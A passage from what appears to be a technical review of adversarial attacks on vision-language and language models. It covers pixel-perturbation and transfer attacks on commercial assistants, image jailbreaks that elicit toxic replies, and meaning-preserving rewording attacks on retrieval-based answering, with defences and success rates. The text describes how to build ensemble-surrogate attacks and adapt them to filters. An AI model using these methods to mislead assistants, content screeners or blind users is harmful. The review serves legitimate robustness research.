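5. Repeat, usually for between ten and a few thousand rounds.

Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step is 2 and a colour value starts at 100. If its gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108 because clipping undoes any further step. (The clipping is the "projection" in the name.)

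LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which have 338,688 colour values. Changing one value slightly has a tiny effect on the loss, but the attacker changes them all at once, each in the direction that raises the loss, so the effects add up. With random noise, the effects mostly cancel out. To make the model produce a chosen text, the attacker calculates the loss using that text in place of the correct answer and moves each value in the direction that lowers the loss.

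Following the gradient works much less well on text, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". The attacker can use the gradient to find promising token swaps, but each swap is a large jump, so the gradient's estimate of its effect is often wrong and the attacker has to try many candidates.

Researchers had demonstrated the main attacks on vision-language models by 2023. *VisInject* describes two more results besides those of Carlini and colleagues discussed earlier. Schlarmann and Hein altered images by as little as 1/255 to make models write captions containing web addresses chosen by the attacker. Qi and colleagues found that a single altered image could make aligned models follow many harmful instructions, including ones not used to create the image.

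### The vision encoder as the weak point

An attacker can compute gradients through the vision encoder alone. Zini and colleagues found that this took much less memory and time than using the whole model and still worked well on several models. Developers often leave the encoder undefended, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) points out that many training pipelines freeze it while they tune the projection module and the language model.

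The best evidence comes from swapping encoders. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares versions of LLaVA with different encoders under attack. It scores their captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people and can go above 100. Under attack at 8/255, a version with a robust encoder scored 75.6 on COCO, a standard set of photographs, while a version with the ordinary CLIP encoder scored 8.4. Combining the two encoders removed nearly all the protection, with a score of 10.9.

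They also added random noise to attacked pictures before the ordinary encoder processed them. This raised the similarity between the features (the encoder's output vectors) of the attacked and clean pictures from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and the model's answers recovered too. So at least part of the damage is present before the language model runs. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery doesn't hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

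*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) disagrees about where the weakness lies, concluding that robustness is "not primarily a property of the visual encoder". It examines every layer of the encoder and the language model on 200 COCO images and finds that the model's internal representation of a picture can be corrupted while the answer stays correct. Testing the encoder alone can therefore overstate the harm. But this doesn't show that the language model can make up for a weak encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained the language model and projection module on attacked pictures and kept the ordinary CLIP encoder, the average caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and their strongest attack still reduced it to zero.

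### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training builds the attack into training. In each round, the developer runs projected gradient descent to find a harmful change δ, then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed picture:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ].

Doing this for a whole vision-language model is expensive, so most defences train the encoder separately and then put it back. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual point of comparison. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains a new one, φ, to give an attacked picture nearly the same features as φ₀ gives the clean one:

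minimise over φ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ].

The training needs no captions or labels because the original encoder supplies the target. The features of clean images also stay close to the original ones, so the language model can use the new encoder without retraining.

The FARE encoder does not match the original encoder perfectly, and the model loses accuracy on ordinary pictures. With an encoder trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA's COCO score fell from 121.3 to 108.7 and its average accuracy on four sets of visual questions fell from 54.5% to 48.5%. The loss was largest on questions that require reading text in the picture, where accuracy fell from 42.9% to 31.0%. The model also became worse at telling which objects were in a picture. Its F1 score fell from 86 to 77 on a test of whether it reports objects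 that are not there.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes this trade-off as inherent in adversarial fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues attribute much of it to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's original features, and they tested encoders without this requirement.

### Predicting which robust encoders will work

Building a vision-language model around every candidate encoder would take a lot of computing, so Malik and colleagues first ran a smaller test. They trained a single linear map W to turn a robust encoder's features into CLIP's, using clean images and leaving both encoders unchanged. CLIP's image features can be compared directly with the features of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", so the mapped encoder can classify images without further training. They then attacked the mapped encoder with ten steps of projected gradient descent at 1/255. An encoder that still classifies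 well under this attack has features that are both robust and easy to relate to language.

The encoders that did well, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, were adversarially trained on huge numbers of captioned web pictures and then on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did poorly. The test's prediction held when the researchers built full models. With the ImageNet-only encoder ViT-B/16, LLaVA scored 77.3 on COCO without an attack and 11.3 under the strongest attack, both worse than FARE. This is encouraging, but the researchers built full models with only a few of the encoders they had tested.

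The experiments used 500 pictures from each of six datasets to measure robustness. The ordinary attack ran for 100 steps to push the model away from one correct caption or answer. The stronger attack used several correct captions or answers for each picture, because a model pushed away from one correct caption may produce another. It was then repeated at higher numerical precision on the pictures where it had not yet succeeded.

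| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Captions, 8/255, stronger attack | Answers, no attack | Answers, 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 | 95.5 | 72.2 | 45.3 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
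| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial tuning of LLaVA | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The caption results are for COCO, and question-answering accuracy is averaged over the four question sets. Under the ordinary attack at 8/255, that accuracy was 12.5% with CLIP, 25.9% with FARE and 32.5% with AdvXLCLIP-L.

FARE's caption score drops from 48.6 under the ordinary attack to 17.9 under the stronger one, with nothing else changed. A study that used only the ordinary attack would have reported a score nearly three times as high. An even stronger attack might also lower the higher scores in the table.

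AdvXLCLIP-L had the adversarial training on web pictures and captions but not the later stage on ImageNet. It is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder and scores only one point lower on clean captions. A larger version scored 122.7, slightly above CLIP. So robustness does not require the heavy loss that comes with FARE, at least for captions. Even the best models still do much worse under attack. The model in the last row of the table answers 30.2% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 54.5% for an ordinary model that is not under attack.

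In another experiment, Malik and colleagues fully tuned LLaVA around each encoder in the same way, and the gap remained. This suggests that the advantage did not come only from training the rest of the model around the new encoders. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, FARE scored 18.0 on COCO and AdvXL-G scored 47.1.

### Does the training data or its scale matter?

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images paired with text is the critical factor, and that scale without text is not enough. Their comparison doesn't quite establish the second claim, because the main example of training without text, ViT-B/16, is also a smaller encoder trained on far less data. Either difference could explain its poor results. A fair test would need an encoder with equally large adversarial training on images alone.

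*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) offers some independent support. Its experiments fine-tune CLIP on attacked pictures using CLIP's original training objective, which matches each picture with its text. This did not improve robustness when the training data was ImageNet pictures and their class names, but it did better than earlier methods with web pictures and their real captions. However, the attack budget was only 1/255, and even then one version fine-tuned with the new method classified only about 34% of pictures correctly under the stronger of two attacks, compared with 56% without an attack.

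Adversarial training of LLaVA's language model and projection module helps if the encoder is already robust. The last row of the table shows the results of tuning these two parts on attacked images with the encoder frozen. Accuracy on questions under the stronger attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, while the clean COCO score fell from 120.3 to 112.8. Tuning the encoder as well reduced the average caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because this short stage damaged what the encoder had learned in its much longer earlier training.

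### Forced captions and toxic replies

Malik and colleagues also tried to force models to produce particular captions. They used 25 pictures, with three target captions for each, and ran each attempt for 10,000 steps. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, success rates approached 100% at both 4/255 and 8/255. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while the models with AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted the attacks. In one example, a model with Sim-CLIP, an encoder trained much like FARE, captioned a picture of a bowl of soup "Please reset your password."

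The toxicity experiments used the method of Qi and colleagues, which pairs an altered picture with text prompts meant to elicit offensive replies. They used about 1,200 prompts and much larger budgets. The Detoxify classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies above 0.5 counted as toxic.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Toxic replies, 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
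| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial tuning of LLaVA | 196 | 252 | 261 |

None of these models were trained against jailbreaks, so robustness to spoiled captions carries over to a different goal. But at 128/255, where the noise is plain to see, the model with FARE gave more toxic replies than the unprotected one. Malik and colleagues report no count for unaltered pictures, so some of the remaining 200 or so replies may be due to the prompts. The attack also did not always find the worst case, since the count for CLIP drops as the noise limit rises from 16/255 to 64/255.

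### Disrupting an answer and inserting text

An attack that changes an answer may still fail to make the model say what the attacker wanted. *VisInject* measures these two outcomes separately. It combines seven target phrases, seven pictures and 15 harmless questions, and tests four open models with up to four billion parameters. Every tested model was also used to build the attack against it. The paper compares 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer to the clean picture and one to the picture attacked with a budget of 16/255.

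| Outcome | Share of the 6,615 pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer differs by a text-similarity measure | 66.4% |
| Judge model rates the change as substantial or complete | 46.6% |
| Answer contains anything related to the target | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Answer contains the target phrase or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Disruption was 60 to 90 times as common as even the loosest kind of insertion. Both exact insertions were of a web address. For example, the attack on a screenshot of computer code made a model describe it as a web browser and include the address. Other answers contained something in the same category as the target, such as "account number" instead of "card number".

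The averages include one model, BLIP-2, that changed none of its 2,205 answers, while the other three changed at least 98.6% of theirs. Without BLIP-2, the average rates are about 99.5% for disruption and 1.1% for any insertion. BLIP-2 compresses each picture into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model, which may filter out the noise. But the paper never tested the optimised image directly on BLIP-2, so the method may instead have failed to carry the attack over. The paper also didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how many of the other models' changed answers required an attack.

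The insertion rate is tiny mostly because of how this attack works. It first optimises an abstract image to produce the phrase, and then a pre-trained general-purpose network turns that image into faint noise for an ordinary photograph. In the paper's tests, this second step often lost the exact wording. Malik and colleagues optimised the noise directly on each photograph and made an unprotected model produce their chosen captions nearly every time, with a smaller noise budget. Inserting text is therefore harder than disrupting an answer, but not 90 times harder for an attacker who can run thousands of optimisation steps per picture.

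The judge in *VisInject* was also less well validated than the paper suggests. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was checked against labels from another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the paper describes as "a human labeller". Agreement between two models can't reveal mistakes that both make.

### Stickers, fog and blur

Models that are robust to small pixel changes may see more as people do, in which case they should also do better on other difficult pictures. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 22 models, including six robust versions of CLIP, four of them trained with FARE. One test used typographic attacks, which are photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels. Another used ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that an older classifier gets wrong but people usually get right.

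The robust versions did worse than standard CLIP on these tests, with an average accuracy of 31.6% on the labelled objects and 34.2% on ImageNet-A. This is consistent with how they were trained. A sticker changes a small area by far more than 4 steps out of 255, so the training doesn't cover it. FARE also copies the original encoder's features for clean pictures, which include photographs of stickers. If the original encoder gives too much weight to written words, the copy will too. Heat maps from Jia and colleagues fit this explanation, since the robust encoders spread their attention more evenly but were still sensitive to text.

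SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders without adversarial training, did best overall, perhaps because of its broader training data. All these results come from encoders with small modules added for each task, and Jia and colleagues caution that complete vision-language models may behave differently.

Malik and colleagues tested complete models on images with ordinary damage and found the same weakness. The table shows the percentage fall in COCO caption scores from the mildest to the most severe level of each kind of damage.

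| Damage | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

The robust encoders cope well with compression, which, like the attacks they were trained on, makes small changes to many pixels. Fog and low contrast instead shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, which may leave little usable information for an encoder that has learned to ignore small differences. Malik and colleagues stress that their encoders beat FARE on these tests, and they mostly do, but plain CLIP beats both by a wide margin on fog and contrast.

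*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 newer open models on images with 133 kinds and levels of ordinary damage, and averaged most results over nine of the models. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, a severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which shuffles pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging the picture in a way that leaves resampling errors caused the largest drops, of up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, but some of that drop may not be real error, because flipping a picture can change the correct answer to a question about what is above or below something.

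How strong the damage looked to a person was therefore a poor guide to how much it hurt the models' performance. Model size was no guide either, as the Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters had the same share of severe failures, 3.8%.

Saxena and colleagues also ran the questions with no picture at all. Removing it lowered scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge. A model can look robust on MMMU-Pro because it hardly needs the picture. One model scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro, on average, with damaged pictures than with clean ones. Studies of adversarial attacks rarely report scores without pictures, although these would show how much of a model's remaining accuracy under attack depends on the picture.

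### From an open model to a closed product

White-box results give an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy of one open model, at one budget, on one set of pictures. Nearly all the figures from Malik and colleagues are for LLaVA-1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. They can't be read as success rates against a commercial assistant, because an outsider can't compute that assistant's gradients and usually doesn't know which encoder it has, how it resizes or compresses uploads, or what filters check its replies. The attacker may not know the question either, whereas most attacks in this section were optimised for the exact question the model received.

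Keeping a product's weights secret doesn't make a weak encoder robust. An attack built on an open model may transfer to a product with a similar encoder, so the product has to be tested separately.

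## Adversarial images made on one model and tried on another

In the usual transfer attack on a closed model, the attacker starts with a source photograph, such as a street, and a target photograph, such as a pizza. The attacker adds faint noise to the street photograph until open vision encoders represent it much as they represent the pizza, then asks the closed model to describe the altered photograph. The attack succeeds if the description fits the pizza.

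### Matching a target picture

Write fₘ for the m-th open encoder, x for the source and t for the target. The attacker looks for the change δ that will

minimise over |δᵢ| ≤ ε the sum over m of D(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t)),

where D measures how far apart two sets of features are. A common choice is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 0 when they point the same way. The search is projected gradient descent again, but the loss no longer involves a question or a correct answer. This keeps the attack cheap. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, report about 109 seconds per picture for their own method, PRAF-Attack, on Nvidia A100 chips.

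An encoder cuts a picture into patches and produces a vector for each patch, plus one that summarises the whole picture. Early attacks matched only the source image's summary vector to the target image's. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) presents M-Attack, which matches randomly cropped regions with the target so that the noise captures more of the target's detail. FOA (2025) groups the patch vectors into clusters and pairs the source's clusters with the target's.

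*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends FOA to a method called IAU-FOA, which puts less weight on clusters that have no good counterpart. IAU-FOA also averages the gradient over several copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance, which favours noise that works on all of them.

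### Why the noise carries over

The attacker relies on separately trained encoders having similar features. Many encoders were trained on huge collections of captioned web pictures, so a pattern that counts as evidence of pizza in one often does in another. The best evidence that closed models share these features is that the attacks work on them.

The gradient from one encoder reflects both the features it shares with other encoders and its own quirks. Using several encoders (a surrogate ensemble) helps because the shared parts add up while the quirks partly cancel. If the quirks were unrelated and equally large, adding the gradients from five encoders would multiply the shared part by 5 and the quirks by only √5, or about 2.2.

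*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of encoders matters. Its method, FRA-Attack, also filters fine-grained patterns out of the gradient, on the theory that these are mostly quirks. With three CLIP encoders, it succeeded on 76.8% of pictures shown to Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.5% of those shown to GPT-5.4. With one encoder, the rates were 23% and 6%. The same change cut M-Attack's success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 from 49.2% to 1%.

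Using more than three encoders seems to help much less. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack succeeded 23.4% of the time with three encoders in a study by Yuan and colleagues, and 21.9% of the time with five in a study by Jia and colleagues. A later version, M-Attack-v2, succeeded 37.9% of the time with three and 38.3% with five. The two extra encoders came from outside the CLIP family, so they should have added variety. However, the studies worded their caption requests differently, which could hide a small benefit.

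Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for pairing clusters carefully. Suppose that bringing a correct pair of clusters closer together moves the closed model towards the target by A, and that bringing a wrong pair together moves it away by B. If a share q of the matching weight goes to wrong pairs, a small step gains roughly

A(1 − q) − Bq.

With ten clusters and equal weight on every possible pair, q is 0.9, so the step helps only if A is more than nine times B. Better pairing lowers q. The argument assumes that correct pairs help on the closed model, which is what makes transfer possible, and the paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't establish this for any particular closed model. The experiments do support the pairing itself. In a test on 100 pairs of pictures, removing the pairing lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 69.2%.

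More steps don't always help, because the noise can start to fit the surrogates too closely. On the same 100 pairs, IAU-FOA's success rate rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then fell to 82.5% after 400.

### Success rates on commercial models

For the main test, Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 source pictures with 1,000 target photographs chosen at random from COCO. They altered each source picture, changing no colour value by more than 16/255. They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered source and the target in no more than 25 words each. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success. The attacker had one try per pair. The last five models in the table are newer, and were tested in August 2026.

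| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| **Average of these six** | 34.8% | 53.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not tested | 24.5% | 55.7% |
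| GPT-5.6 Terra | not tested | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 55.3% | 81.2% |
| **Average of these five** | not tested | 41.7% | 66.7% |

Most of the drop from 75.0% to 66.7% comes from the choice of models. Three of the five newer models are OpenAI's, which resisted the attack best in both groups. Weighting each company equally gives averages of 75.0% and 71.9%. The rate on OpenAI's models did fall, from about 68% to 59%, while the rate on Google's rose slightly.

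These successes are unlikely to be coincidences. COA, an older attack that Jia and colleagues ran on the same pairs, succeeded only 0.1% of the time on the first six models, so captions of unrelated pictures almost never reach 0.5. The successes also did not depend on the source and target being alike to begin with, since their average CLIP similarity was 0.475 for successes and 0.466 for failures.

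Letting the model reason before it answers made little difference either. Yuan and colleagues compared three models with and without reasoning, and FRA-Attack's success rate changed by less than three percentage points on each. This fits the idea that the error arises in the encoder, since the model would then be reasoning from an incorrect representation of the image.

### Why M-Attack's success rate fell

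M-Attack became known for success rates of over 90%, far above the 22% to 54% in the table, but it reached those rates only on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. In the same test of 100 pictures, the M-Attack paper reported 78% for Gemini 2.0 and 29% for Claude 3.5.

The judge probably did not cause the fall. The 2025 and 2026 studies gave it the same scoring instructions, and three research groups that reran M-Attack on GPT-5.4 got 21.9%, 23.0% and 23.4%, which is unusually close agreement for this field.

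The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. The M-Attack paper counted any score above 0.3 as a success. The scoring instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", so a caption could pass by sharing a general theme with the target. In the paper's larger test of 1,000 pictures against GPT-4o, 86.8% passed at 0.3 and 61.4% at 0.5.

The models also changed. Wang and colleagues found that, at the 0.5 threshold, M-Attack succeeded 68.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 23.0% on the newer GPT-5.4. At 0.3, Yuan and colleagues got 55.4% on GPT-5.4. Going from GPT-4o at 0.3 to GPT-5.4 at 0.5 lowers the success rate by about 63 points. The stricter threshold accounts for 25 of those points if it changes first and 32 if the model changes first, so the threshold and the model have effects of similar size.

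M-Attack's success rate fell on newer OpenAI models but rose on newer Anthropic ones. At the 0.3 threshold, it was 29% on Claude 3.5, but Yuan and colleagues measured 77.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.5% on Claude Opus 4.6. At the 0.5 threshold, Wang and colleagues found that M-Attack, FOA, M-Attack-v2 and PRAF-Attack all succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. Perhaps Anthropic switched to an encoder that is more like the open ones, but outsiders can only guess. M-Attack's fall on OpenAI's models is poor evidence that commercial models in general are becoming harder to attack.

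### How the protocol moves the number

Yuan and colleagues scored the same attack at several thresholds. These are FRA-Attack's success rates on 1,000 pairs:

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
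| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |

An author could truthfully report 94% or 12% for the same pictures and the same model. The figures at 0.9 probably understate how often the attack worked. Two captions can name the same subject but differ in detail, and even two captions of the same unaltered photograph might not always reach 0.9.

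A separate keyword count suggests that 0.5 is a sensible middle threshold. GPT-4o chose up to three main nouns from each target caption, and Yuan and colleagues checked whether those nouns or their synonyms appeared in the altered image's caption. On Claude Opus 4.6, at least one appeared 92% of the time, most appeared 76% of the time and all appeared 28% of the time. The 76% figure almost matches the success rate at 0.5. On GPT-5.4, the figures were 73%, 52% and 20%, and the 0.5 threshold was a little stricter than requiring most of the nouns to appear.

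A low threshold can also make attacks that hardly work look successful. At a threshold of 0.3, four weak attacks on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had success rates between 54% and 68%, not far behind M-Attack's 72%. On the closed models, the same four never exceeded 9%. Something about Gemma's captions must raise the scores, and running the unaltered source pictures through the same procedure would show how much.

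Results also depend on the choice of pictures. IAU-FOA's average over the same six commercial models was 85.5% on 100 pairs and 75.0% on 1,000. Jia and colleagues used 100 pairs to choose several of the attack's settings, which might have inflated the 85.5%, but M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also scored about 10 points higher on 100 pairs, so the smaller set was probably easier. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 75% on one model has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, and averaging over six models doesn't remove that error when all six receive the same pictures.

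Studies can give the same attack different perturbation budgets. AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator to build its pictures, succeeded on 27.7% of pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the IAU-FOA study and 1% in the FRA-Attack study. Jia and colleagues exempted it from the 16/255 limit, while Yuan and colleagues applied the limit to every attack. Yuan and colleagues also tested it on only 100 pairs, but the small sample can't explain so large a gap.

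FRA-Attack's average success rate over three closed models was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. With full access to an unprotected open model, Malik and colleagues could force it to produce an exact caption nearly every time at 4/255. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives real protection against very faint noise, but much less at 16/255. Noise of that size may be visible. Jia and colleagues measured the similarity between IAU-FOA's altered pictures and the originals for only three examples, which averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical.

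### Filtering the picture first

A company could process every upload before its model receives it, in the hope of removing the noise. Jia and colleagues tried six such filters on 100 pairs, with these average success rates for IAU-FOA over the six models:

| Filter | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that preserves edges (total variation) | 73.7% |
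| ComDefend, a learned compressor | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned purifier | 58.7% |

The paper describes no attempt to adapt the attack to the filters, so the 58.7% success rate is for an attacker who doesn't know about DISCO. An attacker who does know should succeed at least as often. They could include the filter in the attack's search, as IAU-FOA already does with changes of brightness and colour, which raised its success rate from 67.5% to 85.5%.

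Light blurring worked much better against FRA-Attack. In another test with 100 pairs, it cut the success rate from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4. Yuan and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to the blur either, so the 3% rate may reflect a weakness in this version of the attack more than the strength of blurring as a defense. JPEG compression barely affected the attack, and cropping the edges and enlarging the rest raised its success rate on GPT-5.4 to 59%.

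### Image jailbreaks transfer much less well

The evidence on transfer is very different for images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests than for images meant to make it misdescribe a picture. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, using images optimised to make one model, or several at once, comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to build them but hardly ever on others, even those with the same vision encoder. They found partial transfer only between near-copies, such as models with the same starting point and slightly different training data, or two stages in the training of one model. Optimising the images on a larger group of models very similar to the target also improved transfer.

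The failure of jailbreak images to transfer between models with a shared encoder strongly suggests that the cause lies after the encoder. To get a wrong caption, the attacker only has to make the encoder's output resemble its output for a real photograph of, say, a pizza. The rest of the closed model then produces the caption, because every developer has already trained its model to describe pizzas. No ordinary photograph makes models drop their refusals, so the attacker has no equivalent output to copy. The search instead finds vectors that happen to push one particular language model, through one particular projection module, towards compliance. A model with a different projection module or language model may respond to the same vectors quite differently.

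Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations, and prove for a simple case that attacks on representations can fail to transfer between two networks that compute the same function. They argue that image jailbreaks behave like attacks on representations because the language model receives the image as vectors. They also built image attacks that transferred between vision-language models, and found that attacks on representations could transfer when the two models' projected image vectors were arranged similarly.

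*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) also reports that one image, optimised on several models together, had some success on models left out of the optimisation. It is therefore too strong to say that image jailbreaks don't transfer. Failing to find a transferable image doesn't prove that none exists, and better methods may find more, as happened with captions.

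Still, the present gap probably reflects a real difference in difficulty. Part of it comes from the tests, because a caption attack only has to produce a roughly similar description of one picture, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image that would work for many harmful requests. The lack of a common target explains why their images worked on the models used to make them but failed on others with the same encoder, which the difference in tests doesn't explain. The lack of a common target also suggests that pictures of written instructions are an exception. They have the same meaning for any model that can read them, so such an attack doesn't depend on noise transferring.

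### What a wrong caption shows about harm

These experiments show that an attacker can often make a commercial model describe a picture as having a different main subject, without access to the model or any queries to it while building the attack. This matters wherever people or software rely on the description, for example when a blind user asks what is in a photograph or a website screens uploads. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with goals closer to these uses and got commercial models to misread hazardous content as safe.

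A success rate for captions doesn't show how often an attack would cause harm. Wang and colleagues mention autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as reasons for concern, but they tested randomly paired everyday photographs and asked only for a one-sentence description. A driving system has many frames and often other sensors, and a doctor asks about particular details. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results hold for specific questions or longer conversations. They also didn't design their attack for screenshots full of text, which make up much of what an assistant looks at when it operates a computer.

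The attacker also controlled the exact digital file in these tests. A printed picture photographed by someone else would lose some of the noise, and an uploaded picture might too if a consumer app resized or compressed it.

The published rates may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The tests allow one altered picture per pair and choose both pictures at random. An attacker who wants a model to identify a picture as a pizza can try many photographs of pizzas, check each result on the actual product and use only the one that works.

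## Text changes that make ordinary answers wrong

Text attacks can also target harmless requests. The attacker changes the wording of a question, or the text around it, until the model answers wrongly. The answer may be false, contradict a document the user supplied, or be stated with far too much confidence.

### The altered question has to mean the same

These attacks reveal a weakness only if the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. If the edit changes the question's meaning, a different answer may be correct, and the test would then count that answer as a failure.

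The check that needs the least computation converts both questions into vectors and requires the vectors to be similar, but one small word can change a question's meaning without moving its vector much. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a stricter rule that requires a judge model to classify each question as implying the other. One original question in the paper was only about a finance firm's competitors, while its rewrite was about competitors that belong to the same industry. Because the rewrite adds a condition, the original arguably does not imply it, in which case the rewrite should have failed the check.

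An attack's measured success rate can be much too high if the altered problems no longer have their original meaning or if correct answers are marked wrong. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, had a language model add text to maths problems, up to 20 times each, until DeepSeek V3 got them wrong. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering, was also marked wrong on 114 of the 574, a transfer rate of 20%. But when people read these 114 problems, they found that only 60% still had their original meaning, and that R1 was really wrong on about 80% of those. This leaves about 55 problems and a transfer rate of about 10%.

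In 2021 Boxin Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE by running 14 attack methods on standard language tasks. They found that about 90% of the automatic edits changed the meaning or misled human readers too, so they kept only examples that passed human review. In 2023 Kaijie Zhu and colleagues published PromptBench, later renamed PromptRobust, which altered the instructions given to the model using typing errors, synonyms, added sentences and paraphrases.

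### Rewording questions about a document

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has retrieved. Sharma and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed only the question. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether the new question was equivalent to the original and whether the answer was faithful to the document.

In one example, the document describes a former granary in Duisburg and mentions that its construction in 1936 transformed the technology of concrete silos. Asked for the building's "original purpose", Gemma 3 1B correctly answered that it was a granary. When the attack replaced "original purpose" with "initial intent behind the creation", the model answered that the intent was to transform the technology of concrete silo construction. The wording of this answer comes from the document, but the document describes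 the transformation as a result of the construction, not its purpose.

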